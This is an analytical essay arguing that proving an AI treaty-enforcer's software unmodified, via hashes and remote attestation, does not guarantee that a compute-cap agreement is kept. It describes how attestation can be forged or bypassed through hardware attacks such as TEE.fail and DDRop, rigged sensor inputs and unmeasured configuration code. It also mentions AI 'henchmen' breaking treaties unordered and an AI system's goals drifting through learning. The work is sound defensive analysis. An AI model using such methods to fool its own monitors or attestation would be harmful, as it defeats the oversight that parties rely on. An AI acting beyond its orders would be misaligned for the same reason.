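# Why proving an AI enforcer unmodified does not guarantee that its commitments are kept

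## AI enforcers, commitments and proofs that software is unmodified

An AI enforcer is an AI system that the parties to an agreement appoint to make them keep it, and to which they give the means to do so. Such systems have been proposed mainly for states, which have no court or police force above them to enforce their agreements. Part of the appeal is that outsiders can inspect software in a way they can't inspect a government. Two rivals could go through the enforcer's program together, approve it, and later ask for proof that nobody has changed it. That proof would not guarantee that the commitments in the agreement are kept.

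A commitment is a course of action that a party binds itself to now and may later want to abandon. Its credibility is the probability another party assigns to the committed party carrying it out when the time comes to act.

### The commitment problem

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but the kidnapper can see that the prisoner would have no reason to stay silent once free, so a deal that both want falls through. Schelling wrote that parties need a binding promise "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". He pointed out that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued. Being sued is a burden, but nobody would lend to a firm that was immune to lawsuits.

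Several of the devices Schelling listed work by taking a decision away from someone. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the driver. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house can bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, show the seller the bet, and get the lower price. Schelling noticed that the seller can get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. He also found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves.

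The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the same difficulty to explain why states fight. Because war harms both sides, there should be some division of the stakes that both prefer to fighting. They may still fail to agree on it because one of them would have an incentive to renege, which Fearon called a commitment problem. He compared them to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to an open gunfight, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Playing the game repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger killed in the first round can't retaliate in the next.

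His model of preventive war is closer to the case of advanced AI, because there the trouble comes from a shift in power. Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period, and both discount each later period by a factor δ. State A is rising. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on. The winner of a war settles the division for good, and fighting costs B an amount c. Once A has grown, it will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, and B can work this out in advance. Even if A offers B everything in the first period, B does better to attack at once whenever

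δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and each side loses 1 by fighting. An even split for ever is worth 5 to each state, and war today is worth 4 to each. Both prefer the even split, but B cannot count on getting it, because from the second period A will demand nine-tenths of the total. The best peaceful future open to B is therefore worth only 1.9. B attacks, and both states end up with 4 instead of 5, even though neither has misread the other. Fearon's historical example is 1914, when Russia's military power was growing and Austria and Germany feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint might have suited everyone, but it would have been so plainly unenforceable that there was no point in proposing it.

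*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Both sides could also gain a great deal from an agreement that holds. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a case in which the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. If each side's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of what it holds, each values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share equally would give each side 5,000.

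Both states should therefore sign early, while neither can tell who will pull ahead. But if one later becomes confident that it can take almost everything by breaking the deal, it has a strong reason to do so, and the ordinary deterrents, a damaged reputation and some sanctions, are minor compared with what it would gain.

### Forms of AI enforcer

Forethought considers several solutions. Some need no enforcer, such as growing at the same pace so that neither side gets far enough ahead to make a decisive grab, or signing an agreement for a limited term and then renegotiating. AI enforcers come in two main forms.

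An AI enforcer is an AI system to which a state hands some decisions in order to bind itself. The system will act on the agreed terms even against the interests of the state that built it. It might retaliate against the other side's breaches, even when deterrence has already failed and retaliation no longer makes sense. Or it might respond to its own builder's cheating by damaging the builder enough to make cheating not worthwhile. Forethought likens the retaliating version to "Dead Hand", the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, though it expects AI to be much less crude and able to answer a small breach with a small response. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, treats the Soviet system as an example of a simple automatic commitment, and adds in a footnote that the Soviets inexplicably told outsiders little about it. Such a system deters only those who know about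 it and believe in it, so the other party has to be able to inspect it. Forethought concedes that it may be difficult to confirm from outside what a rival's self-binding system is set up to do.

The other form is a third-party enforcer that the parties build jointly. Forethought's version is an impartial military, strong enough to deter defection and controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the terms. The standing objection to a world police is that any force strong enough to do the job becomes the thing most worth capturing. Forethought answers that jointly designed AI systems could, in principle, have motivations that are tamper-proof and easy to verify. The hope is that nobody could buy off a program both sides had checked, the way Schelling's seller could buy off the third party. Leskelä discusses a weaker arrangement, an arbitrator that several AI systems build together and that only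 judges whether each of them means to keep its word. It isn't an enforcer in the sense used here because it cannot punish anyone.

A milder arrangement is for states to restrict the AI agents that already work for them. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, defines treaty-following agents as those that generally carry out their principals' instructions loyally but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. Most would have economic, logistical, military or intelligence jobs, and they would interpret the treaty only to regulate their own conduct. The article warns of AI "henchmen", agents that break a treaty for their state's advantage without being ordered to. The state could then deny responsibility, but its partners could not trust the denial. Treaty-following agents would remove that suspicion. However, they would not punish a breach, and their design does not prevent a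 state from giving the forbidden job to people or other software.

### The compute-cap agreement

In a hypothetical agreement, states A and B commit to sharing future resources equally. Each also caps its computing for AI at 100 units of processing power, so that neither can race ahead and take everything. They jointly build an AI enforcer and put it in charge of the cap.

Computing is a natural thing to limit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes, among other reasons, that frontier AI requires it and that large clusters of chips are physical objects, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

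The enforcer has three sources of information: power meters at the data centres, a register of who holds which chips, and reports from human inspectors. All three are common in the literature. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven, a register of chip locations in seven, and monitoring of power consumption in five. A power reading alone reveals little, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods describes how to learn more from it. Verifiers with temporary access to a data centre can run sample workloads, learn which patterns of power draw and network traffic go with harmless use, and then watch from outside for departures from those patterns.

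When its information shows that a state has exceeded 100 units, the enforcer confiscates the deposit that the state handed over at signing and cuts power to the offending site. The deposit derives from Schelling's bet. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that once every chip sits in a controlled facility, an operator can shut down a whole facility from a single point, and they treat this as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, similarly requires the chips to be switched off and kept off, under continual verification, where the treaty's technical body finds that its checks cannot give enough assurance. In the compute-cap agreement, a program makes this judgement instead of an institution.

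Suppose that after some years A is slightly ahead and calculates that 140 units would give it a permanent lead. Without the enforcer, A would be Fearon's rising state and B would have reason to strike first. Because of the enforcer, A has to weigh that gain against losing its deposit and having a data centre shut down. But B is relying on a program that may well run on a machine in A's territory, and someone with access to that machine might change the limit for A's sites to 200. B will want regular proof that this hasn't happened.

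### How a party checks that software is unmodified

The enforcer is "unmodified", in the narrow sense used here, if its program and its model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how an AI model behaves) are bit-for-bit identical to the version both parties approved. Showing this involves four technologies.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The function that AMD's processors use for this purpose produces a hash of 384 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and no one knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Two parties can therefore check whether their files match by comparing 96 hexadecimal characters instead of many gigabytes.

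Reproducible builds let people check that the program a machine runs matches the source code they read. Engineers review source code, which a compiler then translates into the running program, and the translation can differ slightly each time. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists some common causes: a nondeterministic compiler, a software component whose version nobody fixed, and a timestamp in the file. Any of these changes the hash. Engineers remove all such variation from a reproducible build, so A's team and B's team can each compile the published source in their own building and get the identical program.

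A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor meant to shield a program from the machine's owner. The AMD design that Asad and colleagues describe encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host's software never holds, and it detects tampering with that memory. The design treats the software that manages the machine as hostile, so it suits an enforcer running on a rival's premises fairly well.

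In remote attestation, that hardware signs a statement of which program it loaded, and someone far away can check the statement. On AMD's processors, B's check would go roughly like this.

1. **Load.** The host machine places the enforcer's program in protected memory, one page (a small fixed block) at a time.
2. **Measure.** A separate security processor on the same chip hashes each page as it arrives, along with the page's address and the running hash of everything before it. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every byte and on the order of loading.
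3. **Sign.** B sends a random number. The enforcer passes it to the security processor, which puts it in a report of about a kilobyte together with the measurement, and signs the report using a key derived from secrets fused into the chip at manufacture.
4. **Compare.** B checks that the signature traces back to AMD's root key, that the chip's firmware is recent enough, and that the report contains B's random number, which rules out an old report sent a second time. Then B compares the measurement with the approved value, which both states computed beforehand from the reproducible build.

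If the two values match, B has good evidence that a genuine AMD chip started the approved program. Someone who had extracted the chip's secrets could still forge the report, which researchers have shown to be possible on one generation of these processors. The measurement covers only what the machine loads at launch. Model weights would normally load from disk afterwards, so the approved program has to hash them and stop if the hash is wrong.

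### What exists today

No AI enforcer for states exists, and nobody is close to fielding one. The closest working systems only check things. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data that they did not reveal to one another. Trusted execution environments are commercial products, and recent generations of Nvidia's AI chips include them. Harack thinks they are good enough to start verifying ordinary commercial AI work, but notes that their designers did not plan for attacks by great powers and that it might be foolhardy to rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break in.

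Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements between states, while others will need major investment in new equipment. They thought that, with serious effort, verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years. One scheme they outline would need special-purpose verification hardware inside the data centres and a further data centre that both sides have verified. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design in which operators commit to records of their computations in advance and verifiers check random samples of them. As of 24 November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were still exploring what the two countries could and could not verify about each other.

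The diplomacy is at an earlier stage than the engineering. After a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). That month Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An AI-controlled army of the kind Forethought imagines would be hard to reconcile with that understanding, but an enforcer holding only deposits and a power switch might not conflict with it.

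## The argument from unmodified software to kept commitments

When B's check succeeds, B learns that the program running on A's territory is the one both states approved. B also wants to know whether A will stay under 100 units. The check doesn't show that directly, but supporters of AI enforcers have serious reasons to think it comes close to showing it.

### The case for a verified enforcer

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. It defines AGI as AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. One use it describes is close to the compute-cap agreement. Nations with different values could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems whose goal is that compromise, and give those systems enough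 military power to enforce it. The paper says the ability to build AI with arbitrary goals "could provide a solution to commitment problems".

Finnveden and colleagues reached this view partly by asking why governments have failed to last. Leaders die, and their successors want something else. Armies and security services launch coups, or stand aside while others do. The evidence on ageing is mixed. They cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but also an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without ageing. Dependence on human supporters is probably the larger problem. A bribe works on a guard who wants something besides doing the job well, and nearly everyone wants other things, such as safety or status. An AI system with well-chosen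 goals might not want anything else, and it would not age or die.

Machines can also preserve software exactly, with far better protection against copying errors than any constitution or priesthood has had. Suppose a stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping in a year. If three separate machines each hold a copy, and once a year they restore whatever value the majority holds, an error survives only if at least two copies flip in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance of an error surviving falls to about one in a hundred million. These figures assume that faults are independent, which is reasonable for small hardware errors but not for sabotage. Machines can run a program reliably in much the same way, with several performing each step and passing on the most common answer. Finnveden and colleagues note that a calculation of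 *w* steps then needs a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is feasible even when *w* is huge.

Joint design should also make the enforcer harder to capture. This is Forethought's answer to the old objection to a world police. Leskelä makes a similar point about AI systems that build an arbitrator together. If several have roughly equal abilities, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased the result. In the compute-cap agreement, A's and B's engineers would each read the whole program before either state handed over a deposit.

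The argument is clearest in game theory. Leskelä traces the idea of agents checking each other's source code to early writing on AI safety, and points to Moshe Tennenholtz, who used it in 2004 to define a "program equilibrium". In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both cooperate. Suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other's program before it moves, and both submit one that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, so here a check for identical code is enough to produce cooperation in a single round, without reputation or police. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

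But in the game, a referee gives each program the other's true source code and then plays the move each program returns. Two states have to do both themselves.

### The six conditions

For A and B, the argument from an unmodified enforcer to a kept agreement needs six premises.

1. The approved program is running. The machine that decides about deposits and power must be executing the program and weights that both states signed off, with the limit still at 100. The proof bears directly on this and, if the hardware is sound, settles it for the moment of the check.
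2. The program is right as written. It must order the penalty whenever a state exceeds 100 units and at no other time, including in situations nobody tested. A mistake in the version both states approved passes every later comparison, so the proof does not rule one out. It does carry earlier work forward, since whatever the engineers established about the program at signing still applies to the copy running now.
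3. Its inputs are true. If A runs 140 units, the power meters, the chip register and the inspectors must between them give the enforcer enough information to work that out. The proof does not cover what they report. The states could extend attestation to the software inside a meter, but that would not reveal a cable laid around the meter.
4. It stays running and connected. The enforcer needs electricity and a working network at the moment when A makes its dash for a lead. A successful check at noon shows that the program was running at noon. If the replies stop, B learns that something is wrong, though not whether A caused it.
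5. Its orders have enough effect. Someone or something has to transfer the deposit and open the circuit breaker, and the loss has to outweigh what a permanent lead is worth to A. The proof has no bearing on either, because the hash is the same whether the deposit is a billion dollars or a hundred.
6. Its rule still means what the parties meant. The states chose 100 units because, at the time, that was too little for either to race ahead. If A later learns to do with 100 units what used to take 1,000, the enforcer will correctly find no breach. The proof doesn't help here, and it may even be a slightly bad sign, since an unmodified program is one that nobody has updated.

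If all six hold, the enforcer makes A and B keep their commitment. If any one fails, B can no longer infer from the state of the software that the commitment will be kept. The agreement may still survive, though B would be unwise to count on it. A may stay under the cap for its own reasons, or because it wrongly believes the enforcer works. Or two faults may cancel out, for example if a meter reads a third too high and the program's limit is also a third too high.

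Finnveden and colleagues address each of the other premises as well as exact copying. They assume that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. They suppose an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, so that nobody can switch it off or ignore its orders. It has the resources to watch everyone, in the extreme case with one AI assigned to each person, which makes it hard to deceive. To keep its founding rules clear, it can store whole artificial minds that discussed those rules at length with the founders, and consult them when a new kind of case comes up. Even then, they are less sure that the AI systems' goals would stay the same than they are about the storage and the dominance.

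The enforcer in the compute-cap agreement has a few meters and inspectors, a register, a deposit and a power switch. Its program may be just as durable as anything in *AGI and Lock-in*, but B can't take the million-year stability from that argument and leave out the dominance. (Whether a more capable enforcer could make up the difference by defending itself is a separate matter, taken up later.)

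### Same bits, same behaviour and the promised result

Someone who calls an enforcer trustworthy could mean that it has the same bits as the approved version, that it will behave as the parties expect, or that the agreement will produce the result they were promised. These meanings are easy to confuse because in ordinary software all three are usually true at once. A calculator with the right program gives the right sum, which is all its user wants from it.

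The enforcer's program can be modeled as a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns an order, *f*(*x*). The input includes the latest reports, whatever the program has recorded so far and any random numbers it uses. Proving that the program's bits are unchanged proves that *f* is unchanged, so the same *x* will produce the same order. But the proof doesn't determine *x* or what happens after the program issues the order.

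It helps to write out the whole chain. Let *w* be the amount of computing A is really using, let *s*(*w*) be what the sensors report, and let *g* stand for everything that turns an order into an event in the world, from the network to the circuit breaker. Then

result = *g*(*f*(*s*(*w*)))

The commitment is about how the result depends on *w*, but attestation covers only the middle function, the program. Suppose A bribes or rigs every source so that *s* always returns 100. The enforcer then receives the same report whether A runs 90 units or 900, so it must either penalise A at every level of computing or never penalise it, and neither enforces a cap. This is true of any program the two states could write. The program also makes no difference if *g* ignores its input because the breaker is welded shut.

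This also shows why protecting the program may only move the attack elsewhere. B originally feared that A would change the limit for its own sites from 100 to 200, which attestation would catch. But A could leave the program alone and arrange for every report to show half the true figure. Half of *w* exceeds 100 exactly when *w* exceeds 200, so the enforcer would make every decision as if A had doubled the limit, and the hash would still match. Falsifying all three sources at once could well be very hard, but how hard depends on the meters, registers and inspectors, and can't be determined by examining the code.

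The same gap exists with human officials. A village might limit each person to 100 buckets a week from a shared well and have a judge fine anyone who draws more. The judge is incorruptible and knows the rule by heart, but she doesn't visit the well and relies on a weekly count from the well-keeper. One farmer draws 140 buckets and pays the keeper to write down 100. The judge applies the rule correctly to the count and finds no offence. The farmer escaped the fine without needing to bribe her, so an investigation of her character would rightly clear her.

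Now suppose the keeper is honest. The judge learns about the 140 buckets and orders the farmer to pay a fine. The bailiff who should collect it is the farmer's cousin, and he stays at home. The order is lawful and is what the village wanted from the judge, yet the farmer keeps the water and the money. A machine that reproduced her judgement perfectly for a thousand years would protect the well no better if it relied on the same bailiff.

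An enforcer that learns can also change its behaviour while its software stays unmodified, even when nobody lies to it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction guarantees that a machine stores data and executes programs correctly, but doesn't protect against unpredictable changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI system that acts in the world must learn new facts and adjust its rules of thumb, and if its goals aren't cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, some of that learning may change those goals. In the notation above, the system's memories are part of *x*, so two copies of the approved program with different histories can respond differently to the same breach, although both started from files with the right hash.

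### Whether anyone claims a guarantee

A defender of AI enforcers could accept all of this but call it trivial, because every safeguard depends on what surrounds it and surely nobody believes that a matching hash guarantees peace.

Some authors have written of guarantees, though usually about something narrower. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements specified by humans, and called this the only path that "guarantees safe controlled AGI". Their proofs would show more than that the software is unmodified, because they would also cover whether it meets the requirements that people thought to write down. The abstract of *Treaty-Following AI* describes a "verifiable and self-executing" mechanism with which states could guarantee that their AI agents will abide by a treaty, provided the scheme first proves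 technically and legally feasible. That guarantee covers the conduct of the agents, not the success of the treaty.

An article in Lawfare goes further, saying that the United States and China could use cryptographic techniques to verify each other's compliance with a treaty. According to the article, one party could run a program on its private data and show the other only the output, and the other could be certain that the correct code ran on the correct data. But although cryptography can tie an output to a particular set of records, it can't show that the records include all of a state's data centres.

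Forethought makes a weaker claim and says that a deal need not be guaranteed to work. But it still relies on verification to answer the danger of capture, arguing that the enforcer's motivations could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. This only addresses capture that works by changing the enforcer's motivations, and the farmer captured the judge's court without changing hers. A state that controls the enforcer's meters or electricity has considerable influence over it, and a state that commands the people who carry out the enforcer's orders may have more.

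This objection includes Forethought's own worry about checking a rival's self-binding system from outside. Forethought doesn't repeat the worry for a jointly built enforcer, presumably because joint design is supposed to remove it. Both states know what the program is because they designed it together, but B can't learn from the design what the installed copy is connected to. What the enforcer is doing depends on both the program and its connections.

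Other sources acknowledge the gap more fully. *Treaty-Following AI* lists ways in which outsiders might hijack or deceive an agent, including faked interfaces and false certificates of trust. It also raises the problem of verifying that both sides' agents are running with the agreed instructions and will continue to do so. Leskelä comes closest to stating the general point, arguing that even if one agent could examine another's internal structure in detail, it would take considerable resources to make sure that the other hadn't secretly changed something relevant in its environment beforehand. However robust a commitment device looks, an intelligent agent can still arrange its surroundings so that it can defect. For example, A might have finished an unregistered data centre the year before it signed. Leskelä doubts that any rule could fully prevent this. A rule against hiding any relevant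 context would be impossibly strict, because even tiny differences in what two parties know could turn out to matter.

The reply is right that careful authors don't promise certainty, but B doesn't need it. With Forethought's numbers, and B's satisfaction measured as the base-10 logarithm of its resources, the gamble of having no deal is worth 2 to B, and an equal share under a deal that holds is worth about 3.7. In the worst case, B ends up with a single unit, worth 0, whenever the deal fails. Even then, B should sign if the chance of the deal holding is better than 2 in 3.7, or about 54 per cent.

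To judge whether its own agreement clears a bar like that, B has to estimate all six conditions, and the proof is direct evidence about only one. The mistake would also do practical harm. *Treaty-Following AI* claims, as one advantage of its scheme, that states could manage with less pervasive and less intrusive human inspection, which has often been a sticking point in arms control. Reducing inspection would be dangerous for the compute-cap agreement, because the inspectors are the only one of the enforcer's sources that could notice a cable bypassing a meter. If A and B sent them home because the hash matched every morning, they would lose evidence about the enforcer's inputs that the hash can't replace, since it only verifies the program.

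## What the proof shows about the software itself

B relies on its morning check to show that the approved program is running, and on its engineers' earlier review to show that the program is correct as written. Both have weaknesses that can go unnoticed when the hash matches. The manufacturers of the signing hardware did not design it to resist tampering by the building's owner, and any flaws the program had when both states approved it are still there if nobody has changed it.

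### What an attestation rests on

An attestation is a signed report, so B can trust it only as far as B trusts the key that signed it. With an AMD processor, B has to assume that AMD put no back door in the silicon, keeps its root keys secure and writes firmware without exploitable flaws. Asad and colleagues, who list these assumptions, describe the arrangement as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one. That suits a cloud customer who worries about a dishonest administrator. It is more awkward between states, because the trusted company has a home government. An engineer at Ritual, a company that builds on this hardware, argues in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep root key material for every processor they ship, and that a government could compel them to disclose it. The engineer admits that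 this is speculative, but B could hardly ignore the possibility if the chip maker were based in A.

Attackers can also obtain the keys without the maker's help. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone can extract the root secret from the first generation of AMD processors to support this form of attestation. Anyone with that secret can forge the part of the report that gives the firmware version, so B gains nothing by requiring up-to-date firmware on those chips. *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software-only attack on AMD's technology. The attack lets the software that manages the machine read and change a protected program's memory, or forge valid attestation reports.

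The security processor also measures the software only at loading, so the hash can't reveal whether someone alters the code in memory afterwards. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal to use attestation against cheating in computer games, accepts the same limit. AMD's hardware separately protects the running program's memory, but B is then relying on that protection rather than on the hash.

Some of what acts as code may also go unmeasured. The Ritual engineer's example is the configuration tables that the host machine passes to a protected system at start-up. These tables contain instructions that the system executes with access to its private memory. According to the post, Google's cloud publishes no signed reference values for these tables, so a customer could verify the whole approved image and still run instructions supplied by the host.

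B's random number rules out an old report, but it does not show where B's data goes next. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covered research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that joins an attestation to an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the two, and none prevented an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server and then encrypts its data for a malicious one. The enforcer's power meters would be such clients, so each could verify the real enforcer and then send its readings to a machine belonging to A.

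### TEE.fail and the attacks that followed

A state that houses the enforcer can open the computer and attack the hardware directly. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had defeated protections from all three leading makers of server and AI chips this way. They extracted attestation keys from a machine with Intel processors that Intel's own system rated fully up to date. With those keys they could sign any report they liked for software running with no protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they took a secret signing key from a program inside the protected area, despite a feature AMD had added to stop similar earlier attacks. They also presented an attestation from an Nvidia chip in a different computer as if it came from their own, so that AI workloads passed Nvidia's check while running unprotected.

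Their second-hand equipment cost under $1,000. Previous work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. The Ritual engineer notes that one of the forged Intel reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest level of trust.

Intel and AMD both published advisories, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported their position that the products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access. Asad and colleagues defend that limit, and think the new attacks confirm that the design should not promise protection against physical access. The design does not require trusting a cloud company as the operator of the software, but it does require trusting the same company, as the keeper of the building, not to attack the silicon. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*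 (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to cover.

For ordinary cloud computing, the makers have a reasonable case, because a large provider has armed guards and being caught stealing from a customer could ruin its business. That case doesn't hold for the compute-cap agreement, because the party that controls the building is the one whose cheating the enforcer is meant to detect.

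Repairs have been slow. Intel has indicated that an update can't fix existing processors, because the weakness is in the circuits that encrypt memory. An earlier Intel design for personal computers resisted this class of attack, but it protected at most 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. That trade-off matters for an AI enforcer because a large model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that Intel has discontinued the stronger design, partly because of its effect on performance, and concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic as of 2026. AMD's current firmware runs a check at start-up against one family of physical attacks and includes the result in the attestation. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that the company is building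 physical protection into silicon, though apparently for its Versal line of programmable chips and not for server processors.

Meanwhile, the attacks have improved. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a device whose parts cost $159, excluding labour and development. After one brief visit to install it, the attacker works entirely in software. On Intel's technology, the researchers started their own virtual machine, which could contain any back door they chose, and it passed remote attestation as if it were the trusted one. The forgery works even with Intel's optional stronger mode of memory protection. The earlier TEE.fail attack only listened to traffic between processor and memory, whereas DDRop changes what the processor reads (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). Its developers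 say it is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date system using this Intel technology.

De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker might get those few minutes with the machine through a rogue technician, tampering during delivery, or access that a government compels. If the enforcer sits in A, then A's government employs the guards and writes the law, and it stands to gain a permanent lead in AI. It could load a version of the enforcer with the limit for its own sites set to 200, then forge a report that passes B's check because it contains the approved measurement and B's fresh number. A passing report from a machine in A's sole custody is therefore weak evidence for condition 1. It is weakest when A most wants to cheat, because A will then spend the most on forging it.

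### Joint custody

Several commercial users of this hardware have already drawn that conclusion. Some blockchain networks used to admit any machine that could produce a valid attestation. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had further controls on who could join or added them afterwards. The engineer says attestation covers the chip and the software but not custody, meaning who physically holds the machine and whether it is protected from tampering.

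Sakurai's proposal adds a statement of custody. An organisation signs the unique identification numbers of the processors in its own guarded buildings. A remote party checks that signature along with the usual attestation, and the extra check takes about five milliseconds. A machine in an attacker's basement fails the check, even with a stolen attestation key, because the maker's certificate ties the key to a chip that isn't on the organisation's list. However, Sakurai sets aside attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines. If a ministry in A signed for the enforcer's processor, the signature would confirm B's original worry that the machine was in A's hands.

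So the signature would have to come from a body that A and B run together, and that body would need a building. Harack and colleagues describe a suitable one, a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement jointly build, maintain and secure. They intended it for checking secret data without revealing it to either side, but an enforcer could also run there. Both sides would inspect all the hardware and review the code before use, then monitor the site continuously. TEE.fail and DDRop both require someone to handle the machine unobserved, so this arrangement addresses both fairly directly.

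A tamper-evident enclosure, a sealed cabinet whose seals or sensors reveal that someone has opened it, does a similar job on a smaller scale. It won't keep out a determined government, but it lets B find out about a visit that would otherwise have been secret. How well such measures would hold up against a state is uncertain. In 2025 Harack and colleagues still saw a need for research on how to inspect data-centre hardware and how to monitor it closely enough to rule out local attacks.

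Inspectors also can't fully check the chips. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can feasibly verify the entire structure of a finished advanced processor, and that the techniques that might do so would destroy it. The states could take some chips apart and use the rest, but if A has doctored one processor in a batch of 100 and inspectors take apart 90 at random, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the doctored chip is among the ten left. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could instead jointly make simpler verification devices in factories that use older technology. These might suit a small enforcement program, but a large AI model would run very slowly on them, if at all.

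Another safeguard is to run several copies of the enforcer. The Ritual engineer points out that sharing a secret among more operators weakens secrecy, but having more operators run the same program strengthens integrity, because a single honest one can expose a wrong result. A and B could each host a copy, put a third in the neutral data centre, feed all three the same reports and act on whatever order at least two of them give. A has easy physical access to only one of these machines. Majority voting also protects stored data from random errors, but here the protection comes from the rivalry between A and B. With only two copies, a disagreement would reveal a problem but not whose machine was at fault.

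Attestation might also cover what a program does after it has started. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI agents on scientific computing clusters. It records the files an agent opens, the network addresses it contacts and the programs it starts. Every second it signs this evidence and sends it to a verifier, which compares it with a list of permitted behaviour and can suspend the agent. The researchers staged four kinds of attack that hijack a properly authorised agent. The system detected each kind in all three trials, typically within about half a second, and raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions.

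An enforcer's list might allow it to read from three sources and send orders only to the bank and the circuit breakers. A doctored copy would break that rule if it contacted a ministry in A, but not if it secretly applied a limit of 200, because it would then read the meters and order nothing, as an honest enforcer does on most days. Li and colleagues note that the guarantee is only as strong as the list. They also assume that the defender controls the cluster, so their method would help in a jointly run data centre but very little on a machine that A runs alone.

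### Flaws in the approved version

Even if joint custody works and condition 1 holds, condition 2, that the program is right as written, may not. People who build attestation systems recognize this distinction. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". Asad and colleagues add that if someone plants a back door in a program before launch, the hardware will accurately report the measurement of the backdoored program.

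In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in one system. They wanted to solve the problem that users can't tell whether a company offering an AI agent online runs the safety filter it claims to run. In their design, the company loads its private agent into a trusted execution environment, inside an open-source program that contains the filter and handles all the agent's input and output. The hardware measures that outer program. Each answer can then come with a signed report containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer, so a user can confirm that this filter ran on this exchange without seeing how the agent works.

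Jin and colleagues then attacked their own system. They changed a line of the filter's code ten times, altered a random byte of the report a hundred times and altered the answer a hundred times. Verification detected every change. The filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 per cent of unsafe material (a recall of 0.54), and about four in ten of the items it flagged were safe (a precision of 0.59). A user could be sure that the filter had run, but the odds that it would stop something harmful were only slightly better than even. The researchers warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

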